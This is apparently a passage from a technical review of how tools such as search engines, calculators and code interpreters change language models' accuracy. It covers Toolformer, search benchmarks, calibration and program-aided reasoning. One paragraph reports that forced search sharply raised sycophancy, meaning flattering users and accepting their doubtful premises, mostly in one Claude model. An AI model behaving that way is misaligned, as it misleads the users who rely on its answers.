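The translation test pairs an English passage with a question in another language. Tool calls raised scores in all six languages, but only by 0.2 to 1.8 points. Toolformer still scored below plain GPT-J in German, Chinese and Arabic, mainly because fine-tuning on web text had lowered its scores. Plain GPT-J scored 23 to 27 when the questions were in English.

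Dateset asks questions such as which day of the week it was 30 days ago. Toolformer used the calendar for 54.8% of them, and its gain of 21.4 points comes from that tool. TempLAMA asks about facts that change, such as a footballer's current club. Toolformer used the calendar for only 0.2% of these questions, and its smaller gain came from the search engine and the question-answering system. The best approach would be to get the date and then ask about that date, but Toolformer was limited to one call per question. Its training data also had no examples of one call using another's result, because GPT-J had sampled every call independently.

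Because the rule encouraged calls, these results are closer to "always use a tool" than to a free choice. When Toolformer made a call only if that was its most likely next step, it called on 40.3% of T-REx statements and scored 47.8, compared with 53.5 under the looser rule. To some extent, it made calls where it needed help. It got 44.3% right among the statements it chose not to look up, compared with 34.9% of all statements when calls were disabled. On WebQuestions, it called on only 8.5% of questions under the stricter rule, and nearly all the gain disappeared.

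Schick and colleagues also applied the method to smaller models from the GPT-2 family. Apart from Wikipedia search, the tools helped only models with about 775 million parameters or more.

### Gains against tokens

Wang and colleagues compared the gains of several tool-using systems with the number of tokens each used. The table gives their figures for Toolformer, with token counts per test question. It also gives Toolformer's gain over the control with tool calls disabled, calculated from Schick and colleagues' results.

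| Task | Gain over plain GPT-J | Gain over calls disabled | Training tokens | Test tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +30.4 | +25.9 | 3,864 | 421 |
| Facts | +14.7 | +11.8 | 642 | 269 |
| Dates | +13.0 | +12.5 | 509 | 202 |
| Question answering | +5.8 | +4.9 | 1,101 | 189 |
| Translation | −0.2 | +0.9 | 606 | 274 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that tools help most where language models are naturally weak, as with exact calculation. The tiny effect on translation fits their point that a translator is usually another neural network. Ranking the tasks by how much tools help gives almost the same order with either baseline. But the 0.2-point loss on translation disappears against the stricter control, so it comes from the fine-tuning, not the translator.

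The token counts are less reliable. Wang and colleagues assign the same number of training tokens to each task and divide it by the number of test questions, so a task with a small test set appears to use more tokens per question. They also count worked examples in the test prompts, although Schick and colleagues report using none. The number of extra tokens used at test time was therefore probably lower than the last column suggests.

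Training takes computation once, while extra text at test time adds computation to every question. Tools can increase the computation per question even when they offer shortcuts. *The Tool Illusion* (2026) compared three web-browsing agents with and without extra tools and found that the tools generally increased token use, most of all for the agent with the largest tool library.

A model will also overuse a tool if nothing in its training discourages this. *Translate-R1* (2026) trained a model with reinforcement learning and let it call a translator up to twice per answer without penalty. The model's scores improved, but it translated almost everything, including text in languages it already handled well.

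### Choosing the baseline

The choice of questions can determine the result of the comparison. Wang and colleagues report gains of 24.4 points on API-Bank and 45.2 on ToolAlpaca, two benchmarks with tasks written around particular tools. They warn that such gains are expected because the model without tools lacks something the tasks require. A large gain on such benchmarks shows that a model can use the tools it is given, but not how often users' requests would need them.

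Filtering the questions has a similar but milder effect. *TIDE-Bench* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) kept the 500 questions from each large dataset that the small model Qwen3-4B handled worst without tools. On HotpotQA, whose questions combine several facts, the model averaged 0.44 out of 1 on all 7,405 questions and 0 on the 500 kept. This reduces the amount of testing, but any gain then applies to hard questions, not ordinary ones. Even with this filtering, the average change across eight systems ranged from a gain of 26 points on short factual questions to a loss of 7 on a dataset where some questions have no answer.

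The choice of tool-free prompt also affects the comparison. One option is to show the model the tool's schema but forbid calls, so that both prompts look alike. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on two models that answer questions about images and can crop and enlarge part of a picture.

| Model | No tool in the prompt | Schema shown, calls forbidden | Tool available |
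|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 48.4 | 42.6 | 42.2 |
| Qwen3-VL | 53.0 | 40.0 | 61.2 |

For Qwen3-VL, the tool added 8.2 points over a prompt without it, but 21.2 points over the prompt that forbade calls. Most of the larger gain arises because the prompt forbidding calls itself lowered the model's score, so Ma and colleagues use the prompt without the tool as their baseline. Toolformer's control avoids much of this problem because its prompts contained no tool schemas.

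A placebo tool separates the information a tool returns from the business of calling it. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, gave six open models multiple-choice questions about molecules, with chemistry software that could answer every one. In a placebo run, every tool returned "no information". In another run, the prompt already contained the software's report, so the model had no need to call. For two of the models, the percentages of correct answers were:

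| Condition | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning without tools | 52 | 57 |
| Placebo tools | 44 | 51 |
| Working tools | 92 | 75 |
| Report already in the prompt | 99 | 98 |

The gap between the first two rows is the loss caused by the calling procedure. The much larger gap between the placebo and the working tools comes from the information those tools return. Phi-4 used the report almost perfectly when it had it, so the 23 points it lost with working tools came mostly from failing to get the report.

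The wording of a question can also affect whether a model calls a tool. Asked to count the heavy atoms in a molecule, Qwen3-8B called the tool under four of five wordings and was right each time. Under the fifth, which showed the molecule before the question, it counted in prose, ran out of tokens and got the answer wrong. With working tools, the gap between two models' scores on the molecule questions typically varied by 17 points across the five wordings, compared with 2 points when the report was in the prompt. A test that uses a single wording can therefore rank two models in the wrong order. Using the models' built-in format for tool calls largely removed this problem on the molecule questions, but not in tests where the tools returned only intermediate results.

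In *Are Tools All We Need?*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested intermediate steps between no tools and working tools, using school word problems with distracting sentences added.

| Condition | Qwen3-4B | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning, no tools | 85.4 | 90.7 |
| The same, with a prompt in tool-calling style | 84.8 | 86.8 |
| Calls allowed, but the calculator returns a dummy result | 30.6 | 48.8 |
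| Working calculator | 52.1 | 76.6 |

Both models did worse with a working calculator than with no tools. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues attribute the drop between the second and third rows to the calling procedure, and the rise between the third and fourth to the calculator. But a dummy result also leaves the model without the number it called the calculator to get, so the third row probably exaggerates both effects. This problem doesn't affect the difference between the first and last rows.

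These results also suggest that Toolformer's gains in mathematics reflect the weaker models of its time. Qwen3-4B has fewer parameters than GPT-J, but it solved 91% of the problems without a tool before the distracting sentences were added. A calculator can help such a model much less than it could help GPT-J.

### Four ways a tool can change an answer

A single figure for the gain can hide large effects in opposite directions. Ma and colleagues therefore compare the two runs question by question and split the gain, $G$, into four parts:

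$$G=\text{call gain}+\text{schema gain}-\text{call harm}-\text{schema harm}$$

- **Call gain** is the share of questions that the model got wrong without tools and right after a call.
- **Schema gain** is the share that it got wrong without tools and right when tools were on offer, although it made no call.
- **Call harm** is the share that it got right without tools and wrong after a call.
- **Schema harm** is the share that it got right without tools and wrong when tools were merely on offer.

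Take 100 invented questions, of which a model answers 60 correctly without tools. With tools, the results are:

| Without tools | Model makes a call | Model makes no call |
|---|---|---|
| 40 wrong | 25 questions, 12 now right | 15 questions, 2 now right |
| 60 right | 20 questions, 5 now wrong | 40 questions, 3 now wrong |

The score with tools is 60 + 12 + 2 − 5 − 3 = 66, a gain of 6 points. Tool calls fixed 12 answers and spoiled 5, for a net gain of 7. On questions where the model made no call, having tools available lowered the score by a net 1 point. A model that fixed 6 answers and spoiled none would show the same overall gain but would need different training. This model makes needless calls, with 20 of its 45 calls made on questions it could already answer.

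Each part is a product of three numbers. For call gain, they are the share of questions the model fails without tools, how often it calls on those, and how often the call works:

$$0.40\times\frac{25}{40}\times\frac{12}{25}=0.12$$

If training raised the tool-free score from 60 to 80, only 20 failures would be left, and the model, with the same calling habits, would use the tool to fix 6 answers instead of 12. The tool would seem less useful, although the model's use of it had not changed.

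The split into gains and harms is arithmetically exact, but it can't prove that the tool caused them, even though the labels imply it. Some models answer the same question differently on different runs, which produces apparent gains and harms even if the tool does nothing. Ma and colleagues reduced this risk by always taking the model's most likely next token. Running the tool-free test twice and dividing the difference between the two scores into gains and harms would measure the remaining variation.

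They applied the split throughout reinforcement learning with the crop tool. By their measure, better tool-free performance accounted for 70% of the change in Qwen2.5-VL and 78% in Qwen3-VL. Harm from the tool fell steadily, while call gain levelled off in one model and declined in the other, so in using the tool the models mostly learned to avoid being harmed by it. Training without any tool produced almost the same final tool-free scores, 64.4 against 63.6 for Qwen2.5-VL and 67.8 against 68.1 for Qwen3-VL.

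The researchers also read cases that Qwen2.5-VL failed both with and without the tool. In 82 of 100 failures where the model did not call the tool, it should have. In 99 failures where it did call the tool, it cropped the wrong region in 52 and misread the correct crop in another 37.

Guo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *With Tools or Because of Tools?*, found a similar balance in DeepEyesV2 and Thyme, two agents that write code to process images. They looked only at questions where the agent made a call, and compared its answer with the one it gave when the prompt forbade code.

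| Outcome | DeepEyesV2 | Thyme |
|---|---|---|
| Right both ways | 52.3% | 71.3% |
| Wrong both ways | 29.0% | 20.3% |
| Right only with the tool | 9.3% | 4.5% |
| Wrong only with the tool | 9.4% | 4.0% |

Tool calls spoiled about as many answers as they fixed. Guo and colleagues also trained a text-only model on data from the same source as DeepEyesV2's. At least one of the text-only model and the same agent without tools also solved 93.2% of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools, and 96.0% of those that Thyme solved with tools. These shares somewhat overstate how well a single model does without tools, because a problem counted if either one solved it. The tools didn't save tokens either. DeepEyesV2 generated an average of 445 tokens per question with tools and 413 without, and the text-only model generated 275.

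Guo and colleagues then edited the agents' records before the final answer. When they kept DeepEyesV2's code but blanked out the output, the agent's score on a chart-reading test fell only from 88.1 to 87.1. When they kept the output but deleted the code, the score fell to 80.2. On that test, the agent's answers depended more on having written the code than on what the code returned.

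## Factual accuracy: what search adds

Search can supply facts that a model's weights lack, so it is the obvious tool for improving accuracy. OpenAI's WebGPT project of 2021 trained GPT-3 to use a text-only web browser and cite the pages it relied on. In 2023, Vu and colleagues reported in *FreshLLMs* that models did badly on questions about changing facts and much better with search results in the prompt. Current models have more facts in their weights and choose when to search, so researchers have had to measure the gain again.

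In the newer results, search usually helps a lot with short factual questions, but it changed little on everyday questions from chat logs and made estimates of statistics worse.

### Settled facts and changed facts

*Look It Up* (Kale, 2025, revised August 2026) tested the built-in search of four commercial models. It used 783 questions about facts from before the models' training data ended, such as who led the Open Knowledge Foundation in 2016. Each model answered these once without search and once with up to two searches allowed. Another 288 questions asked about facts that changed after the training data ended, such as who runs a company now. Software counted an answer as correct only if it matched an accepted wording.

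| Model | Settled facts, no search | Settled facts, own search | Changed facts, own search | Changed facts, Google pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.5% | 90.7% | 71.4% | 90.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1% | 86.8% | 66.2% | 88.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 52.3% | 84.6% | 68.4% | 87.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.4% | 74.7% | 60.8% | 85.3% |

Without search, the models missed a quarter to almost three fifths of the settled questions, even though the answers were public before the models' training ended. Search therefore helps with older facts that a model never learned or can't recall, as well as with news.

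As expected, the models got every question about the changed facts wrong when they didn't search. They skipped the search on 6% to 12.5% of these questions, which explains only a minority of their errors. GPT-5 got about 82 questions wrong, 23 of them without searching.

The last column comes from a simple pipeline that the models didn't control. For every question, software ran a Google search and took the top two results. The same model then summarised their titles and extracts and answered from the summary. The scores in this column show that the answers were easy to find, but they don't isolate the reason for the gap, because the pipeline changed both the search engine and the decision to search. Always searching would not have been enough to close the gap, though, since GPT-5 scored only about 78% on the questions where it did search.

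OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models. These models probably get more settled facts right without search, so search would help less with those facts, but their training data still can't include later changes.

### Lost answers and failed searches

Kale also compared each model's two answers to the settled questions on which it searched. Claude Haiku 4.5 searched on 681 of these questions. Search corrected 295 of the model's 438 wrong answers and made 33 of its 243 right answers wrong. For GPT-5 mini, search corrected 246 of 363 wrong answers and made 26 of 244 right answers wrong. Some of the changes from right to wrong may reflect ordinary variation between runs.

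The same counts for the two larger models contradict their headline scores. GPT-5 searched on 655 questions and had answered 237 of them correctly without search. Even if it got the other 128 questions right, it would score 47% without search, not the reported 75.5%. With search, it could score at most 83%, not the reported 90.7%. The counts for Claude Sonnet 4.6 conflict with its scores in the same way, and GPT-5 mini's score with search is about three points higher than its counts allow. Only Haiku's figures are consistent. All the figures show a clear gain from search, but the size of the gain is uncertain for the larger models.

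Accuracy on settled facts also fell as the number of searches rose. GPT-5 was right 92.4% of the time when it made no search, 85.2% after one and 71.2% after two. Kale takes this as a sign that unnecessary searches can do harm. But models tend to search more on questions they find hard, so the same pattern would appear even if searching never hurt.

Two annotators took samples of the wrong answers that models gave after searching and sorted them by cause. The ranges cover the four models and are approximate, since GPT-5's shares for changed facts add up to 107%.

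| Cause | Settled facts | Changed facts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor query | 50–60% | 39–47% | Searching for "OKF CEO" when the question was about 2016 |
| Poor source | 23–40% | 40–53% | Using a 1975 article to name Mozambique's president in 1996 |
| Misread evidence | 11–17% | 7–16% | Answering Tokyo from a list of Olympic hosts that included Paris 2024 |

In the first example, the model left the year out of its query and so found the foundation's current head. Most errors therefore arose before the model had good evidence to read. Better queries would help most with settled facts, while for facts that have changed, recent search results matter at least as much as better queries.

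### Confidence after a search

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Kale asked the models to state their confidence between 0 and 1 and calculated the expected calibration error. This measure groups the answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}_b-\text{conf}_b\,\bigr|$$

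Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$, $N$ is the total number of answers, and $\text{acc}_b$ and $\text{conf}_b$ are the group's accuracy and average confidence. A group with average confidence 0.9 and accuracy 0.7 has a gap of 0.2.

With search, the error rose for all four models on the settled questions: from 0.10 to 0.17 for GPT-5, from 0.08 to 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 0.10 to 0.27 for GPT-5 mini and from 0.14 to 0.26 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Kale concludes that access to search makes models overconfident.

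Overconfidence alone can't produce these numbers. If a model were overconfident in every group of answers, its calibration error would equal its average confidence minus its accuracy, which can't exceed the share of wrong answers because confidence can't exceed 1. GPT-5 got 9.3% of the settled questions wrong with search, so overconfidence alone could give it an error of at most 0.093. Either the models also stated low confidence in many correct answers, or the accuracy and calibration figures cover different sets of answers. The evidence suggests that stated confidence became less reliable after a search, but not that it was always too high.

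### Search on quizzes and planted errors

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested recall and search separately in 15 models from 2025. The recall test has 2,104 questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia, selected because they were hard for a set of open models. The search test requires models to use a search tool.

| Model | Recall, no tools | Search test |
|---|---|---|
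| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6% | 73.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 67.9% |

A model with poor recall can still search well. Across all 15 models, recall scores ranged from 15.8% to 76.4%, while search scores ranged only from 60.0% to 83.8%. The two sets of scores correlate at about 0.5. The two tests use different questions, so subtracting one score from the other doesn't give the gain from search.

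*When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (Mosolova and Seddah, 2026) includes a small experiment comparing models' accuracy on the same French quiz questions with and without search. Its benchmark consists of multiple-choice questions from a public quiz website, 8,640 of them in French. Models did poorly on popular culture. For example, only four of 30 correctly identified what is on the pin that Katniss, the heroine of *The Hunger Games*, gets from a merchant. With a DuckDuckGo search tool, Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on the French questions rose from 47% to 79%, and Llama-3.1-8B's rose from 51% to 63%. Random guessing would score 25%.

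Mosolova and Seddah suggest that Qwen gained more because it writes better search queries, a skill newer models get more training in. The result is preliminary and covers only two small models. Searches could also have inflated the gain by returning the quiz itself, since the quiz website publishes its questions freely.

Search also helps models check text that they did not write. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, planted errors in encyclopedia passages and quiz answers, for example by saying that Samsung's televisions run LG's operating system. Without search, Qwen3-8B judged English texts correctly 53.8% of the time, barely better than guessing, while Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 84.9%. Search results made five Qwen3 models better on average at detecting, locating and correcting the errors, and generally helped more than letting the models reason at length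 first. Weaker models gained more than stronger ones, but even with search they could still trail the best models without it.

### Learning to search from the start

Developers usually teach a model to search after it has learned to predict text. Ponkshe, Je and colleagues (2026), in *Search From the Start*, moved this step into pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from ordinary documents. As in Toolformer, software inserted calls into the text. A small model marked places where a search would help and wrote the queries. Software then fetched results from a collection of 134 million web documents and kept those that shared enough words with the document's continuation. Training masked the search results, as usual.

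The baselines had the same architecture as the search-trained models and used about the same amount of computation, but were trained only on plain text. When both could search, the search-trained models did better on average across eight question-answering tests. A search-trained model with 1.4 billion parameters matched or beat a baseline with 3.3 billion. The advantage remained after fine-tuning on search examples, although it was smaller for larger models. At 3.3 billion parameters, the baseline outperformed the search-trained model when both used the same queries from a stronger model.

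Without search, the search-trained models answered fewer questions correctly than the baselines. They also followed the supplied evidence more closely, even when it was false, as when a document might put Einstein's birth in 1889 instead of 1879. This makes them better at using an up-to-date page but also more likely to be misled by an incorrect one.

### Small gains on real questions

In *WILDSEEK*, Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026) studied questions that people had asked chatbots. They labelled 3,077 of these by hand, including 1,162 that a single source could answer, such as "When was the first child labor law passed?" Three models answered with search off and with search forced on. For the single-source questions, an automatic fact-checker split each answer into claims, looked for evidence on the web and scored the answer from 0 to 1.

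| Model | Without search | With search | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.890 | 0.896 | +0.006 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.878 | 0.852 | −0.026 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.867 | 0.916 | +0.049 |

Only Gemini's gain is statistically significant. The researchers tested only for improvement, so their test could not have shown Claude's drop to be significant. Source quality doesn't explain the pattern, because Gemini gained the most but retrieved the smallest share of highly credible sources (63% on these questions, against 77% for GPT-5.4).

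The paper also reports how often answers showed other faults, and search made these more common overall. Ceron and colleagues subtract the failure rate with search from the rate without it, so a negative difference means that search made things worse. Sycophancy, which includes flattering users and accepting their doubtful premises, rose from 9.0% to 19.1% with search, a difference of −10.1, but the paper lists it among the clearest improvements. Results for individual models show that Claude caused the rise. Its rate went from 7.6% to 37.5% on single-source questions and from 10.3% to 48.5% on questions that call for analysis, while Gemini's fell on both. The average failure rate across all the faults rose from 8.8% to 10.8%, a difference that the paper wrongly prints with a plus sign instead of a minus.

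### Estimates that search made worse

Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked models to estimate statistics such as the percentage of people in Germany who are extremely high in conscientiousness. They chose statistics that published sources don't state outright and calculated the true figures from raw data. In a preliminary experiment with 25 questions from each of four datasets, models could search up to five times per question.

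Search made the estimates significantly worse overall, and estimates made with search were better in only 39.8% of comparisons. The median error rose by 140% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 77% for Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Flash showed no significant change. GPT-5.2's median error fell from 5.5 to 2.6, but this result is based on 32 questions and isn't statistically significant. Search gave the better estimate in 47% of comparisons on countries' health statistics, but in only 25% on a detailed health survey of Americans.

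Hobor and colleagues conclude that search disrupts models that are already accurate and helps weaker ones. Their main experiment, which tested models without search, casts some doubt on this. At the same low reasoning effort, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a larger median percentage error (79.6%) than GPT-5.2 (70.6%), so it wasn't clearly the more accurate model. Another possible explanation is that search returns a real figure for the wrong group, year or definition, and the model moves its estimate towards that figure.

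### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from how many questions a model can already answer, which limits both call gain and call harm. Suppose a model searches on every question. If it gets a share $k$ right without search, and search corrects a share $f$ of its wrong answers and spoils a share $h$ of its right ones, its accuracy changes by

$$(1-k)\,f-k\,h$$

Claude Haiku 4.5's results on the questions it searched give $f\approx0.67$ and $h\approx0.14$. With those rates, the change depends on $k$ as follows:

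| Right without search | Change from searching every time |
|---|---|
| 41% | +34 points |
| 76% | +5 points |
| 88% | −4 points |

The break-even point is about 83%. A stronger model would have different rates and would probably spoil fewer answers, so the table shows only the direction of the effect. That direction fits the evidence. In the *WILDSEEK* test, the models scored 0.87 to 0.89 before they searched, which left little to gain. GPT-5.5 started with a similar score in the test of descriptions from chat logs covered under task planning, and required search barely changed it.

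Whether search can correct an error depends on the type of question. Some page lists the head of a foundation in 2016, but probably no page gives the exact survey statistic that Hobor and colleagues asked for, so $f$ is close to zero for that question and only the harm remains. Unanswerable questions are the extreme case, and search made models less likely to decline them.

Query quality also affects $f$. Poor queries account for roughly half of the failures on Kale's settled questions, and may also explain the gap between Qwen and Llama on the French quiz. Ponkshe and colleagues found more direct evidence when they replaced models' own queries with a stronger model's. The baselines, which had learned to search late, gained more from the replacement than the search-trained models.

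The measured benefit of search also depends on how answers are scored. Kale's answers average about two words, so a model that doesn't know the name gets no credit. The fact-checker in *WILDSEEK* scores the claims an answer makes, so a cautious answer can do well even if it leaves out what the user wanted to know. Some *WILDSEEK* questions, such as "Foods high in protein", also have many acceptable answers. Claim-based scoring may hide part of what search adds, while questions chosen because they have one precise answer probably exaggerate the benefit for ordinary users.

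## Multi-step reasoning: what code and other tools add

Search can supply a missing fact, but many questions also require a model to combine facts or carry out a long calculation. Compositional reasoning means answering a question by combining the answers to smaller ones. The blog post *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* gives the example "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Nikola Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon, but a model can know both facts and still answer incorrectly.

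### The compositionality gap

Press and colleagues measured this failure in 2022, using GPT-3 models and questions that need two facts. Each fact is a "hop", and the intermediate answer, here 86, is the "bridge". The compositionality gap covers only the questions where the model gets both hops right, and is the share of these on which it gets the combined question wrong:

$$\text{gap}=\frac{\text{both hops right, combined question wrong}}{\text{both hops right}}$$

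If a model knows both hops for 80 questions and answers 60 of the combined questions correctly, the gap is 20/80, or 25%.

*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) reports that Press and colleagues found that the gap between single-hop and two-hop performance was no smaller in larger models. The 2026 paper found the same in three sizes of GPT-2, which answered 93% to 94% of single-hop questions correctly but only 1% of two-hop questions. Khandelwal and Pavlick's *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) tested newer models on 400 questions each and found that the gap shrinks with size, up to a point.

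| Model | Compositionality gap |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 billion parameters | 72% |
| Llama 3, 405 billion parameters | 39% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion parameters | 74% |
| OLMo 2, 32 billion parameters | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41% |
| DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing first | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 49% |
| o4-mini, which reasons in writing first | 18% |

Llama 3 did no better at 405 billion parameters than at 70 billion. Written reasoning seems to help more than model size, although OpenAI does not publish enough about o4-mini to show what caused its improvement.

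A common mistake is to stop at the intermediate answer. When asked for the capital of Hamlet's country, small models in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) sometimes answered "Denmark". They could answer nearly every single-step question but combined the two steps for only 11 or 12 of 20 pairs. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that models often find the intermediate answer in their early layers but don't use it in the later ones.

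Newer models do better even without written reasoning. In the test that included the Tesla question, models had to answer immediately. Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of two-hop and 34% of three-hop questions right, while Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%.

Writing the bridge down puts it in the context, where the model can use it like any other text. Self-ask, a prompting method from Press and colleagues, does this by having the model write follow-up questions and answer them in turn. A search engine can also supply the answers. A program does something similar by storing each intermediate result in a variable.

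### Writing a program instead of doing the sums

In chain-of-thought prompting, a model writes out its reasoning step by step and does any arithmetic itself. Two papers from November 2022 had the model write Python instead. Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022), in *PAL*, use the example of Olivia, who has $23 and buys five bagels at $3 each. A program in their style works out how much she has left:

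```python
starting_cash = 23
cost_of_bagels = 5 * 3
cash_left = starting_cash - cost_of_bagels
```

The model writes code that sets out the calculation, and a Python interpreter does the arithmetic. Gao and colleagues tested this with OpenAI's Codex on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. They also made a harder version, GSM-Hard, by replacing one number in each question with a random integer of up to seven digits.

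| Method | GSM8K | GSM-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 19.7% | 5.0% |
| Chain of thought | 65.6% | 23.1% |
| Program and interpreter | 72.0% | 61.2% |

In 16 of the 25 cases that Gao and colleagues examined, the written reasoning was nearly identical for small and large numbers, so large numbers mostly made the arithmetic worse, not the reasoning.

Codex scored 23.2% on GSM8K when it had to write the program and also give its result without an interpreter. This shows how much the interpreter matters, but it may exaggerate the effect, because Codex apparently gave the result straight after the code, with no written working.

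The program also helps the model reason. Replacing the variable names with meaningless letters lowered the score from 71.8% to 59.0%, although the interpreter runs both versions the same way.

An interpreter can't correct a bad plan. In the example that opens Gao and colleagues' paper, a bakery bakes 200 loaves, sells 93 and then 39, and gets 6 back from a shop. The chain-of-thought answer is 200 − 132 − 6 = 62. The arithmetic is right, but the model should have added the 6 to get 74. A program that subtracted the 6 would also return 62.

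Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, found a larger gain on questions about financial reports, which often involve numbers in the millions. Programs raised Codex's score from 40.4% to 64.5% on one dataset of these questions. On GSM8K, programs raised it from 63.1% to 71.6%, while a calculator that corrected the sums in the written reasoning raised it only to 65.4%. Chen and colleagues attribute the calculator's smaller gain to the rigid software that had to find those sums in the text.

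The gain from programs on easy problems shrank as models improved. GPT-4 solved 92.0% of GSM8K with chain of thought and 97.2% with programs. On the financial questions, it still gained almost 16 points.

### Chameleon's thirteen modules

*Chameleon* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea from one interpreter to 13 modules, including a search engine, an image captioner and a program runner. A language model plans which modules to run and in what order. For a question about which persuasive appeal an advertisement uses, it chooses modules that read the text in the image, retrieve background knowledge, write a solution and extract the answer. Each module receives the question and the earlier results.

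| GPT-4 with | ScienceQA (school science) | TabMWP (maths with tables) |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 84.0% | 90.8% |
| Python programs | not tested | 96.9% |
| Chameleon | 86.5% | 98.8% |

On TabMWP, Python alone accounts for about six of the eight points that Chameleon gained. On ScienceQA, Chameleon gained 2.55 points when both it and the baseline used GPT-4. The paper's abstract reports a gain of 11.37 points, but the baseline there was an older model, GPT-3.

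Lu and colleagues also disabled single modules, with ChatGPT as the model. Removing Bing search lowered the ScienceQA score by 7.4%. But ChatGPT's plans used Bing on only 3% of the questions, so removing it could have changed at most about 3% of the answers. The reported drop was probably measured only on questions whose plans used the module, so it is a poor guide to how much each module adds overall.

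### A loop over ten million numbers

Suppose a user asks how many numbers up to ten million are divisible by the sum of their own digits. A model can write:

```python
count = 0
for n in range(1, 10_000_001):
    if n % sum(int(d) for d in str(n)) == 0:
        count += 1
print(count)
```

Without an interpreter, the model would have to check each number in text. If each check takes ten tokens, the costs are:

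| Numbers to check | Tokens in text | Tokens as a program |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | about 50 |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | about 50 |
| 10,000,000 | 100,000,000 | about 50 |

A million-token context window has room for only 100,000 of these checks. Errors also build up, as they do over long chains of tool calls. Even one mistake per million checks would mean about ten mistakes over the whole loop.

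With a program, the number of tokens the model processes stays constant as the problem grows only if the data doesn't have to pass through the model. A system of 1,000 equations in 1,000 unknowns has a million coefficients, and putting them in the prompt would lose this advantage, so the interpreter has to read them from a file.

### Lin and Xu's two theorems

*Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (Lin and Xu, 2025) formalizes this intuition, claiming that tools strictly enlarge the set of solutions a model can reach. The paper responds to an argument by Fang Wu and colleagues that reinforcement learning only changes how likely a model is to produce solutions it could already produce.

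Their first theorem concerns trajectories that are reasonably likely. For a problem $x$ and a threshold $\varepsilon$, the empirical support of a model $p$ is

$$\text{supp}_\varepsilon(p)=\{\,y: p(y\mid x)\geq\varepsilon\,\}$$

This is the set of all trajectories $y$ that the model produces with probability at least $\varepsilon$. The theorem states that, for some threshold $\varepsilon$ and some family of problems, the text-only model's set lies strictly inside the tool-using model's set.

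The proof has two halves. In the first, Lin and Xu argue that a tool-using model can produce anything a text-only model can, simply by not calling the tool. In the second, they show that the tool-using model can also do something extra. They take a problem whose solution needs the output of a random oracle, an imaginary program that gives each new input a random string of $m$ bits and always returns the same string for the same input. The tool-using model calls the oracle, while the text-only model has to guess. For a correct trajectory $y^*$,

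$$q_{\text{text}}(y^*\mid x)=p_{\text{tool}}(y^*\mid x)\cdot 2^{-m}$$

With 20 bits, there are about a million possible strings. If the tool-using model succeeds half the time, the text-only model succeeds about once in two million attempts. Any threshold between these two probabilities separates the models.

Their second theorem gives each model a token budget $B$, which covers the prompt, the model's text and everything that passes to and from the tool. Trajectories that use the same algorithm count as the same strategy, and a strategy is feasible if the model can carry it out in at least one way within the budget. The text version of a loop grows with the size of the problem but the program doesn't, so a text-only model can't carry out the loop within the budget once the problem is large enough.

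### Gaps in the argument

The first half of the first proof covers trajectories with any probability above zero, but the theorem is about probabilities above $\varepsilon$. Calling a tool more often can push a text-only solution below $\varepsilon$. Suppose a text-only model writes a solution 2% of the time. A tool-using model calls its tool on 90% of attempts and otherwise behaves like the text-only model, so it writes that solution 0.2% of the time. If $\varepsilon$ is 1%, the solution is in the text-only model's set but not in the tool-using model's set.

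The claim does hold for an ideal system that always knows when not to call a tool, but real models sometimes make needless calls, as described under task planning.

Lin and Xu also conclude that the text-only model's ordinary support (all outputs with probability above zero) is strictly smaller. Their equation contradicts this, because $2^{-m}$ is small but not zero.

The second theorem has its quantifiers in the wrong order. It should be that for every token budget there is a problem size beyond which the text-only model can't carry out the strategy. Lin and Xu seem to have meant this, since they write the size as $n_B$. As written, the theorem is that there is a single size at which the model fails under every budget. But once the size is fixed, a large enough budget always has room for the calculation in text. For example, checking 1,000 numbers at ten tokens each takes 10,000 tokens,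 which fits within the limit of 16,384 that Lin and Xu use in their experiments.

The corrected theorem is still about strategies, not answers. A text-only model can't check every number from 1 to ten million for divisibility by 7, but it can find how many are divisible by dividing ten million by 7 and rounding down to 1,428,571. The theorem matters most for problems without such a shortcut.

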